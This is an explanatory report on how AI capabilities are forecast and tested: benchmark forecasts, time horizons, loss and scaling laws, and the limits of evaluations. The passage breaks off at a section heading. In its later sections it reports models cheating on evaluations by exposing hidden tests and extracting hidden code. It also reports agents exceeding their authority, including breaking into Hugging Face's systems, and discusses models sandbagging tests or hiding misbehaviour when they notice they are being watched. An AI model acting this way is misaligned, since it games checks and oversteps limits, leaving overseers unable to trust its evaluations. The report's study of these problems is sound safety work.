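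Pimpale and colleagues predicted that in January 2026, agents with little elicitation would score 54% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software engineering tasks, and frontier agents would score 87%. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, they predicted 55% and 66%. They also predicted a score of 0.73 on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research where 1 is the level of a human expert.

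Anthropic reported 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. By that measure, the frontier forecast was about 6 points too high, which is well within the method's usual error. A forecast that the 62.2% would stand would have been almost 19 points too low. The team had warned that its forecasts might be too low because they didn't account for reasoning models, but this one was too high. Anthropic's figure isn't a fair test of the 54% forecast, which was for models run with the team's own basic tools.

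The benchmark turned out to be flawed. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that failed all of these but solved everything else would score 84%, so a model that simply wrote good code may have been unable to reach the forecast of 87%. The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which could raise their scores. Pimpale and colleagues had forecast the published score fairly well, but that score had become a poor measure of programming ability.

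### Trends over time

Benchmarks with a maximum score stop being useful once models approach it. METR, a research non-profit, avoids this by measuring the length of the tasks that models can complete. It timed human engineers on software tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI systems. A model's 50% time horizon is how long humans take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the calculation and test how well it works on METR's 228 tasks. In the version they use as a baseline, p is the chance that a model succeeds at a task that takes a person t minutes:

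ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

The constant α measures the model's ability, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, which is 2^(α/β). If α is 6 and β is 1, the horizon is 64 minutes, and the model's chance of success on a task twice as long is about 27%.

GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes. Since then, horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so they form a straight line on a logarithmic chart that a forecaster can extend. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the growth, but they point out that the horizon calculation doesn't use release dates. People noticed the exponential pattern after METR plotted the results, and nothing in the method explains why it should continue.

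Nguyen and Fithian also found that equal steps on the chart don't always represent equal progress. For AI systems, tasks that take a person 2 minutes are nearly as hard as those that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This has little effect on the overall trend. When they plotted each model's estimated ability instead of its horizon, they got almost the same curve as METR. But the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI may change on tasks longer than the current maximum of about 30 hours, and METR's measurements are already unreliable near the top of their range.

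The Epoch Capabilities Index uses similar statistics to combine many benchmarks into one number. It covers more than software, but a point on the index has no everyday meaning, unlike an hour of human work. Its recent trend has been quite steady. In Epoch AI's data up to December 2025, the best score rose by about 15 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 when it came out in August 2025, so continuing at that rate gives about 166 for September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, released that month, scored 167.

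### The dispute over when growth will flatten

No exponential trend lasts forever, and the early part of an S-shaped curve looks much like an exponential. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that an S-curve fits METR's data at least as well as an exponential does. They fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models and found that its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

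A curve of this kind reaches exactly half its maximum at the inflection point, so an inflection in June 2025 would have capped horizons at twice their level that month. METR's estimates rose from about three and a half hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* shows that the next model released after the analysis landed well above the predicted curve.

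Ge and colleagues had fitted the S-curve to minimise squared error, the same measure that had made it seem convincing. Its squared error on the existing data was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. That measure depends mostly on the few models with the longest horizons, whereas METR had fitted a line to the logarithms of the horizons, which gives the early models much more influence. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the two errors weren't directly comparable, and said they were trying to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

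Their more interesting argument treats a model's horizon as the product of two technologies, the base model and the reasoning training added later, each with its own S-curve. The second is still growing fast when the first begins to level off, so the product can look exponential for years. It flattens only when no new technology follows. They estimated that base models passed their inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own on 6 June 2026. METR's chart, as Nguyen and Fithian describe it, ends before that second date, with Claude Mythos in May 2026, so it can't confirm or refute the estimate for reasoning.

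Astral Codex Ten gives a very similar account of the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine and stopped at about 3,500 km/h when nobody had enough reason to build the next one. The two sides therefore agree on a lot about how such trends work, but they disagree about how much anyone can infer from the fact that growth has to stop eventually. The post describes two groups of forecasters who were right that there was a limit but kept expecting it too soon. United Nations demographers repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters expected year after year that the growth of solar power would stall.

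The post recommends Lindy's Law for a forecaster who knows nothing about the causes of a trend. The law assumes that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. If it has lasted T years, the chance that it lasts at least x more is T/(T + x). Counting from 2019, AI progress had lasted about seven years by 2026, so it has a 7/9 chance of lasting at least two more and a 22% chance of ending sooner.

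That answer depends heavily on what counts as the trend. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, about a year and a half before the spring of 2026. If the reasoning era is a separate trend, the same formula gives a 57% chance that it ends within two years. The evidence so far favours extending the exponential over announcing its end, but a developer can't use either approach to predict whether the next technology will arrive on time.

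### From the trend to one particular model

These methods forecast the average or best score in the field on existing tests. A developer or a government often needs to know what one particular model can do, and models trained with similar amounts of compute can differ a lot. Zhang and colleagues found that base models trained with more compute quite often scored lower than ones trained with less.

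Even an accurate time horizon gives little information about which tasks a model can do. A model with a one-hour horizon has an average success rate of 50% on one-hour tasks, but it can reliably do some of them and reliably fails others. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if a model had the same chance of success on every task of a given length, it would succeed every time or fail every time on about 60% of the tasks in METR's repeated attempts. The actual figure was 83%. A security team worried about one particular kind of attack therefore can't tell from the trend whether a model could carry it out.

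Outside forecasters also depend on other people to keep training, testing and publishing. The main leaderboard behind Zhang and colleagues' data closed in March 2025, so they had to evaluate later models themselves.

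## The case for testing: why capabilities do not follow from loss

A developer could know a planned model's loss exactly and still not know which tasks the model will be able to do. This is the central claim of people who think a model's capabilities can be known only after it is trained. Some of their best evidence comes from OpenAI, which has tracked its models' loss for years.

### OpenAI's loss figures

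In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its base models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's internal code. Pachocki, who wrote the post, described the abilities that appeared at each level of loss.

| Loss | Model | Abilities that appeared |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Recent models | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
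| About 0.76 | A recent model he doesn't name | Important results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | None yet | Unknown |

Step-by-step reasoning appeared after loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and cybersecurity skills appeared after it fell by another 0.11, to the 0.8 level. The sizes of these drops give no reason to expect those particular abilities. Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that the abilities would appear at those levels. He expects more of them between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and acknowledges that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for decades, said in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

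Pachocki's statement is especially strong evidence because he favours loss as a measure and wants developers to agree on common limits based on it. He thinks lower loss reliably produces a more capable model, but he can't say what the model will be able to do. Still, the fact that nobody foresaw these abilities doesn't prove that nobody could have. A team that had tried Patel and colleagues' proxy metrics on smaller models might have had some warning.

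Large gains in capability can also come with almost no change in loss, as Mowshowitz noted about GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5, released between them, had a METR time horizon about 50 times as long as GPT-4's. Pachocki lists this as a weakness of loss as a measure, since chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its loss. Conversely, loss can fall without a large gain in capability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical improvements were consistent with scaling laws.

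Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, is concerned that the shape of the loss curve, which is nearly flat for almost three years and then falls steeply in 2026, is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz thinks Ord is probably wrong but accepts that he could be right, because OpenAI used only a small amount of held-out data. If Ord is right, the flat stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 is weaker evidence that capability can grow without a fall in loss. Mowshowitz is also concerned that loss and mathematical ability may have improved together without one causing the other, because almost everything about these models improves over time.

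Microsoft measured the loss of its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data, using the same tokeniser, and got 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, puts that in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. If both companies gave these base models the same post-training and published the scores, outsiders could see how much two models with similar losses differ in capability.

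Google DeepMind researchers have objected more generally that a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. On multiple-choice tests, a model can give more wrong answers even as it gets better at predicting text.

### How a better model can get a question wrong

Schaeffer and colleagues traced the steps from a model's loss on a multiple-choice question to its score. The calculation starts with the probability that the model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could write next. The tester then keeps only the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%. The tester marks the model right if the correct option has the highest probability.

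Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?", and a developer tests two models with these made-up probabilities:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra (correct) | 2% | 6% |
| Sydney | 1.5% | 9% |
| Melbourne | 1% | 1% |
| Perth | 0.5% | 1% |
| Any other text | 95% | 83% |
| Canberra's share of the four options | 40% | 35% |
| Mark | Right | Wrong |

The larger model gives the correct answer, "Canberra", three times the probability that the smaller model does, so its loss on that answer falls from 3.91 to 2.81. But it has also learned that the name of a big Australian city is likely to come next, and the probability of "Sydney" rises even more. A forecast based only on the probability of "Canberra" would have predicted an improvement, but the smaller model answered correctly and the larger one does not.

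Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together as compute increases. They tested five model families, with up to 13 billion parameters, on 12 benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely a model's result followed its training compute, where 1 means that more compute always gave a better result. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions scored above 0.75 when the result was only the probability of the correct answer. That share fell to about 40% when they compared this probability with those of the other options, and it fell further when they marked each answer right or wrong. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

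Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these errors don't cancel out over a long exam. Moving probability from Melbourne to Perth doesn't change the mark if both are much less likely than Canberra, but moving the same amount to Sydney can. Forecasting the exam result would require predicting the probability of each wrong answer to each question. The team thinks this may be possible, but the probability of a wrong answer can vary by many orders of magnitude for any given probability of the correct one.

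This makes scores harder to predict than loss, but they can still be predicted. Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely individual questions follow compute, while most developers want to forecast an average over many questions, which Bhagia and colleagues did successfully for MMLU. The problem also shrinks as models improve, because an option with more than half of the total share wins however the rest is divided.

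### Sudden jumps

A model can also appear to learn a task suddenly even though it improves smoothly at every part of it. Suppose a task has 30 steps, the model must get all of them right, and it has the same probability p of success at each step. It then completes the task with probability p^30.

| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 21% |
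| 0.98 | 55% |
| 0.99 | 74% |

Raising a model's success rate per step from 0.80 to 0.90 would barely change a score that counts only finished tasks, but the slightly smaller improvement from 0.90 to 0.98 turns a model that nearly always fails into one that succeeds more often than not.

Some researchers conclude that jumps like this are artefacts of the metric. They argue that the model's underlying skill grew steadily, and the jump appeared because the test gave no credit for partial success. Running only a few attempts makes the effect worse. The model that gets each step right 80% of the time would complete the task about once in 800 attempts, so 100 attempts would usually show no successes. On this view, forecasters could see the improvement coming if they measured individual steps or ran many more attempts.

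Supporters of testing reply that people use AI systems to complete whole tasks. A program doesn't run if one of its 30 parts has a fatal error, and an attack on a computer network may fail if the attacker gets stuck at the last stage. A security team therefore needs to forecast the success rate of the whole attack, even if the skills behind it improve smoothly.

Measuring success on each step helps, but may not help enough. Suppose a forecaster expects a 98% success rate on each step and could be wrong by 2 percentage points, about the average error in the most successful benchmark forecasts. The model's true success rate on the 30-step task could be anywhere from 29% to 100%. The forecaster would also need to know whether the model notices and fixes its own mistakes, because the simple formula applies only if it never does.

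Giving partial credit doesn't always make scores predictable either. Schaeffer and colleagues tried the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer instead of marking its answer right or wrong. It did almost nothing to restore the link between scores and compute on their multiple-choice questions, even though earlier work had suggested that this kind of metric could remove apparent jumps. This is because the Brier score still depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong options.

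The two sides are partly answering different questions. The first explains why a jump occurred, and the second asks whether anyone could have predicted when it would. Attributing the jump to the metric helps with prediction only if someone has already identified the steps in the task, can measure them in smaller models, and knows how success at the steps combines into success at the task.

### How many tasks follow a trend

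*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, July 2025) reanalysed 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, which had reported that language models scale reliably on downstream tasks. It checked how often task scores lie close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Forecasters hope for this pattern because they can extend the line to predict a larger model's score.

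Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, behaved this way. On some of the other 28, models with lower losses did worse, or did better up to a point and then worse. Others had results too noisy to extrapolate, or showed no trend. The rest showed breakthroughs, in which scores stayed low and then rose quickly. Choosing another metric can sometimes turn a breakthrough into a gradual rise, but Lourie, Hu and Cho cite work on cases where the breakthrough remains.

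Lourie, Hu and Cho also found that the choice of text used to measure loss can reverse a result. They used models that Gadre and colleagues had trained, some on C4, a collection of web text, and others on RedPajama, a mixture that includes code. When they measured loss on C4 and compared it with scores on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, RedPajama seemed to be the better training data. When they measured loss on code in 100 programming languages instead, C4 seemed better, even though the models and their CoQA scores were the same.

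A model trained mostly on web pages may be bad at predicting code but good at following a conversation. Its loss on code would make it look like a weak model with a surprisingly high CoQA score. Pachocki mentions a similar problem with his own figures, since GPT-2's and GPT-3's losses on code are a poor guide to their general abilities.

Lourie, Hu and Cho then compared the 2024 results with those of 200 saved models from another project, ranging from 20 million to 1 billion parameters. Ten tasks appeared in both sets of results. On three of them, the trend looked different, even though loss was measured on the same text and the two sets of models shared some training data.

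- On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores in the 2024 study went up and down as loss fell, while the other project's scores followed a clean trend. The 2024 study had used fewer answer choices.
- On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second project showed no trend. Its models covered too narrow a range of losses, and the trend was visible in the wider range of the 2024 study.
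- On MMLU, scores rose in both projects, but the shape of the rise and the amount of noise were very different.

The BoolQ result suggests that more than 39% of tasks could eventually be predictable, since some that look irregular may only need a wider range of models. Lourie, Hu and Cho say their conclusion is about current practice, and point out that neural networks were once notoriously difficult to train. Lourie's later work with small models supports this more hopeful reading, because it traced many bad forecasts to poor tuning.

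The direct formula from Krajewski and colleagues, which gave accurate forecasts on standard benchmarks, avoids much of this criticism. It doesn't use loss, so the choice of text for measuring loss can't reverse its predictions, and leaving out models that score close to chance removes the flat part of a breakthrough curve. Averages across many tasks are even easier to predict. Schaeffer and colleagues note that Gadre and colleagues found clearer trends when they combined dozens of benchmarks than when they looked at individual tasks.

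These answers are convincing for a developer who wants to know how much better the next model will be at tasks the small models can already do a little. They are much less useful to someone worried about a new ability, such as a kind of cyberattack that the small models cannot yet carry out.

### Why reinforcement learning weakens the forecast

Even an accurate forecast of a base model's scores doesn't show how reinforcement learning will change them. In a common version of the method, the model tries each problem several times, and training makes successful attempts more likely and failed attempts less likely. If all the attempts fail, there is no difference between them to learn from. With 16 attempts, a model that has a 10% chance of solving the problem each time will probably succeed at least once, but a model with a 0.1% chance will fail all 16 about 98% of the time.

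How much a model can learn from reinforcement learning depends partly on how often it produces a good solution by chance. Loss can be a poor guide to this, because it is an average over all the text and rare solutions hardly affect it. In an example from *The Coverage Principle* (2025), a model learns to find paths through two kinds of graph (a network of connected points), one of which is less common in the training data. In the second half of training, its loss continues to fall, but it becomes less likely to find a correct path through the less common kind within a fixed number of attempts. A developer who wanted to use reinforcement learning on those graphs might do better to start from an earlier version with a higher loss.

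*Beyond Validation Loss* (2026), a paper about training robots, collects similar results from several teams. Models with about the same pretraining loss can differ substantially after fine-tuning, and too much pretraining can make the fine-tuned model worse. One model sometimes scores higher than another before reinforcement learning but lower afterward. The chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts can predict the later score better than the ordinary score does. Measuring that chance requires testing a trained model, however, so this predictor improves on loss but still requires a training run.

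However, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found that pretraining loss predicted the results of reinforcement learning well in a closely controlled setting. They trained language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games, then on examples of reasoning about moves, and finally used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. The puzzles are a real example of a task that a single mistake can ruin, because a puzzle counts as solved only if every move is correct.

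Over the range they studied, each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute added about the same amount to a model's score:

R = R_ref + B × log₁₀(C/C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles the model solves in one attempt, C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and R_ref is the score at a chosen reference amount of compute, C_ref. B is the gain in R from a tenfold increase in C, so a B of 0.05 means a gain of 5 percentage points. Models with lower pretraining losses scored higher with the same reinforcement-learning compute, and B grew steadily with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. A billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed a similar pattern.

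This shows that performance can remain linked to pretraining after reinforcement learning. But the chess models were trained on one kind of data and tested in the same narrow field, where loss should be most informative. Shen and colleagues also left the hardest puzzles out of their average scores because the models rarely solved them. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning sometimes led the model to play correct moves it had almost never played before, but it also reinforced wrong ones.

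Zhang and colleagues, who studied a large collection of public models, acknowledge that post-training weakens the relationship between pretraining compute and a finished model's performance. But they found that the best scores developers could reach after post-training were much more predictable than the scores of the pretrained models. A particular model may still fall well short of those best scores.

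### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

Since reinforcement learning is hard to predict from pretraining, some researchers have looked for scaling laws within it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the problem (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). They fitted this curve to a model's results on mathematics problems:

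R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share of problems the model solves before the run, and A is the ceiling it approaches as compute C increases. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. For example, if a model starts at 0.30 with a ceiling of 0.60, a C_mid of 10,000 GPU-hours and a B of 1, it will reach 0.45 after 10,000 GPU-hours and 0.57 after 90,000.

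In their largest test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model and extended it to 100,000. The model's results closely followed the forecast. For a larger model, they fitted the curve to results up to 16,000 GPU-hours and successfully predicted results up to 45,000. When they repeated a smaller run three times, the curve's estimated ceiling varied by about 0.02.

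The curves helped the researchers choose between training methods, because some methods that looked better early on had lower ceilings. Small technical details could also change the ceiling substantially. In one version of the setup, calculating the model's final layer with greater numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. A forecast made for one method therefore may not hold for another.

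These forecasts extrapolate over much smaller increases in compute than the ones for pretraining. In the largest test, the developer had to complete half of the run before predicting the result, so the forecast covered only a doubling of compute. Shen and colleagues point out that the ceiling can't be estimated reliably until a run is long enough for its results to start levelling off. Khatri and colleagues leave to future work any laws that cover different amounts of pretraining compute. Developers have also been scaling up reinforcement learning quickly. OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for it in o3 as in o1.

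Longer forecasts may be possible in simpler settings. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) predicted results at up to 100 times more compute in two video-game environments, although it didn't use language models. Elo ratings were much more predictable than the average game score, so the choice of metric matters here too.

The biggest limitation for a developer is that most of these laws predict performance only on the kind of problem the model trained on. Khatri and colleagues fit their curve to scores on 1,000 problems held back from their training collection. Results on a separate mathematics competition generally improved too. But when they trained with smaller batches of problems, scores on outside tests stopped improving early while scores on the held-back problems kept rising, so a developer who relied on the curve would have missed the stall.

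Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found even larger differences between subjects. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many tasks outside mathematics and programming, one model improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems raised Qwen's programming scores, but again the effects didn't carry over to every other task.

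When Qwen attempted 240 questions repeatedly before and after reinforcement learning, the average number of different strategies it used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model used three strategies in 16 attempts, while the trained model used binary search every time. Training makes the strategies that worked on the training problems more common. This helps on other tasks where those strategies work, but it can hurt on tasks that need a strategy that training made rarer. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question, so a small sample from the original model doesn't include every strategy the trained model will use.

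The effect on the range of problems a model can solve varies just as much. Cheng and colleagues most often found that a model solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. On a puzzle called BoxNet, however, Qwen improved on both measures, from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024. When the team fitted curves to the earlier part of training to predict later scores, the accuracy of the predictions depended on the training problems and the subject of the test. A developer could therefore forecast a model's mathematics scores well and still need to test it on other subjects.

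## What tests settle, and what must be decided before them

Because forecasts leave so much uncertain, developers test every frontier model after they train it. If a model breaks into a practice server, the testers know that it can, but if it fails, they may have given it the wrong tools or too few attempts. Testing also requires a trained model, so the results come too late for anyone deciding whether to begin the training run.

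### What a failed test shows

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a successful test sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but that no test can set an upper bound. Their best example involves buffer overflows, flaws in which a program writes more data than its memory has room for. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of them. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts. The model's weights hadn't changed, so a security team that relied on the first result would have badly underestimated what it could do.

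The number of attempts also matters, since an attacker may be able to make far more of them than the testers could. Testers also choose a limited set of tasks. A model that answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a standard collection will probably answer about 60% of similar questions, but real attackers don't pick their problems from that collection. Testers may not think of some dangerous skills at all. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model also trained on genetic data might identify biological threats that human experts have missed.

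Finally, someone may improve the model after the test by fine-tuning it or giving it better tools. Developers accept this. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI treats the result of a one-time attempt to draw out a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what the model can do, and it has sometimes treated a model as dangerous because it couldn't rule the danger out.

### Barnett and Thiergart's argument

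Many arguments that a model is safe depend on two assumptions. One is that a model that doesn't show a dangerous capability in tests is unlikely to cause harm with it. The other is that evaluators will see weaker "precursor" capabilities before the dangerous ones arrive. Barnett and Thiergart think neither is justified.

How badly the first assumption fails depends on who would use the capability. To rule out misuse by people, evaluators only need to be better than attackers at getting the model to perform. They can have advantages, such as access to a version without safety training, but they lose these if someone steals the weights. An AI system acting on its own is a harder case, because it may be better at using its abilities than evaluators are at drawing them out. It might also fail a test on purpose. Fine-tuning could force it to show skills that people can demonstrate, but people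 can't write training examples for a kind of attack they haven't discovered.

The second assumption is that tests of current models can forecast what future models will do. Suppose a developer fears that a future model could carry out an entire network attack, and checks each new model for the ability to find a single flaw. This works only if models learn to find flaws well before they learn to carry out whole attacks. A single improvement could produce both abilities at once, or the second could follow the first before the next test. The gap could be short because a small improvement at each step can greatly raise a model's success at a long task. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can't reliably forecast the specific capabilities of future models. At best, evaluations show the latest point at which a developer has to act.

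The argument about upper bounds is correct, but it doesn't show how confident we can be that a model lacks a capability when it fails a test after testers have tried hard to elicit that capability. The argument about precursors shows that warnings could come too late, but not how often they would.

### How evaluators respond

METR addresses the first problem by looking for easier tasks that any model with the dangerous capability could do. In METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template that developers can adapt, evaluators try to show that a model can't do such a task even after a serious effort to get it to succeed, which can include fine-tuning it on harmful tasks. Failure at an easy prerequisite is much better evidence that the model lacks the capability than failure at the full attack. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry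 body, describes a similar method. If experts believe that a lack of laboratory skills stops novices from making biological weapons, testers can check whether the model helps novices carry out laboratory procedures. The method's weak point is its reliance on the experts' judgement, since a model might find a route that avoids the obstacle they identified.

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how evaluators deal with the second problem, although METR didn't write it as a reply to Barnett and Thiergart. METR measured a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, then looked for reasons this might be too low. Removing seven faulty tasks raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes, and other scaffolds didn't seem to help. METR also relied on OpenAI's assurances, which it didn't independently verify, that the company hadn't suppressed the model's capabilities or withheld any technique known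 to improve its performance greatly.

The evaluators then extended the trend in the horizons of OpenAI's models. They resampled their data many times and calculated a growth rate and a forecast from each sample. The 97.5th percentile of these forecasts, which they took as their worst case, was a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR judged that even models with a 20-hour horizon would probably be unable to speed up AI research more than tenfold or to survive independently of people. It therefore concluded that OpenAI's next six months of development carried a low risk of either, unless something broke the trend.

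This method combines tests with extrapolation, and METR acknowledged that an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in compute could make the forecast wrong. A related forecast has already proved too low. It covered time horizons for tasks that models solve without writing out their reasoning. The researchers' median prediction, based on data up to April 2026, was that these horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that GPT-6 Astra, released that September, probably has a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in the test.

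### Three results for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates. The model cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic tools.

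| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Evaluators who score cheating as failure assume that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, while those who score it as success give the model credit for work it avoided. Excluding these attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

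Counting cheating as success had mattered much less for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, raising METR's estimate of its horizon only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. For Sol, it multiplied the estimate by more than 20. Depending on the scoring, Sol was either slightly below the worst case METR had projected for April or about 20 times above it.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The test gave no clear answer, so the evaluators had to rely partly on extrapolation. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR reports that this didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

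Models may also recognise that they are in a test and behave differently. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in Sol, and Pachocki expects models to become more aware of both evaluation and training as their loss falls. Neither post gives figures for this awareness or shows how fast it is growing. METR would worry if later models appeared to misbehave much less, because they might only have learned to hide it.

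### Why testing comes late

By the time a developer tests a finished model, it has already paid for the training. It may also have taken a safety risk, depending on the type of danger. The Frontier Model Forum points out that people with few resources can usually misuse a model only once it is widely available, so developers can test for this misuse close to release. But harm could occur during training if a model acts on its own, deceives its testers or is stolen by a skilled thief.

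Employees may also discover problems by using a model at work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's existing tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

OpenAI did much the same after a more serious incident in July 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. It built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was authorised to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the released product, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. But that result was a poor guide to the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within its authority, as OpenAI's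 head of safety systems said in the interview that Mowshowitz quotes.

Developers can move some tests earlier. For Astra, OpenAI introduced a compulsory alignment test before wider internal use. The test protects employees and the systems they work on, but it doesn't help with risks that arise earlier in training.

### The forecasts inside safety frameworks

Since tests come late, developers' safety policies have to include forecasts. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey of company policies, found that they typically schedule evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment. METR's own template goes further by committing developers that adopt it to fit scaling laws to their test results and estimate how much training compute would take a model past each danger threshold. Staff would send the chief executive regular forecasts of when this might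 happen. Before scaling up a leading model, the developer would have to argue that the next increase wouldn't cross a threshold without the necessary protections, and an outside organisation would have to approve the argument.

Under the template, developers would also repeat the full tests at least every six months, and whenever a new model used four times the effective compute of the last one tested. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more arithmetic. Developers would need the forecast too, as the direct formula from Krajewski and colleagues shows. Suppose a model scores 0.50 on a test, the danger threshold is 0.60, and each tenfold increase in compute halves −ln Q, where Q is the score. The score would reach 0.60 at about 2.8 times the compute and 0.63 at four times, so a developer that waited for the fourfold point would discover the danger after the model had crossed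 the threshold. But the forecast works only if current models already score above chance, and for the most worrying capabilities they may not.

Company practice is less formal. According to the Frontier Model Forum, research and safety teams often jointly identify the runs most likely to produce a large jump in capability. They consider the planned compute, any major algorithmic improvements, and whether the model will be a flagship product. If they expect a model to go far beyond the current frontier, they may strengthen security or change the training data before the run. Some developers exempt models below a certain amount of compute, unless the training data are unusually risky, as biological sequences can be.

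During the run, developers can test saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, and watch for sudden changes in loss or benchmark scores. They then only have to predict as far as the next checkpoint. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that it is hard to extrapolate from early checkpoints to a finished model, and developers may learn little from benchmarks on a model that hasn't been fine-tuned yet.

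Governments use an even simpler forecast, based on training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A developer can calculate training compute from its plans, so it knows before the run whether these laws will apply. The 700-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would need about 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold but below the Californian one.

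These thresholds identify models that deserve attention, but they don't predict what those models can do. Barnett and Thiergart point out that better algorithms and post-training can produce dangerous capabilities without more compute. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to comply with both laws, but its separate Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on the legal compute thresholds.

### Asking for evidence before the run

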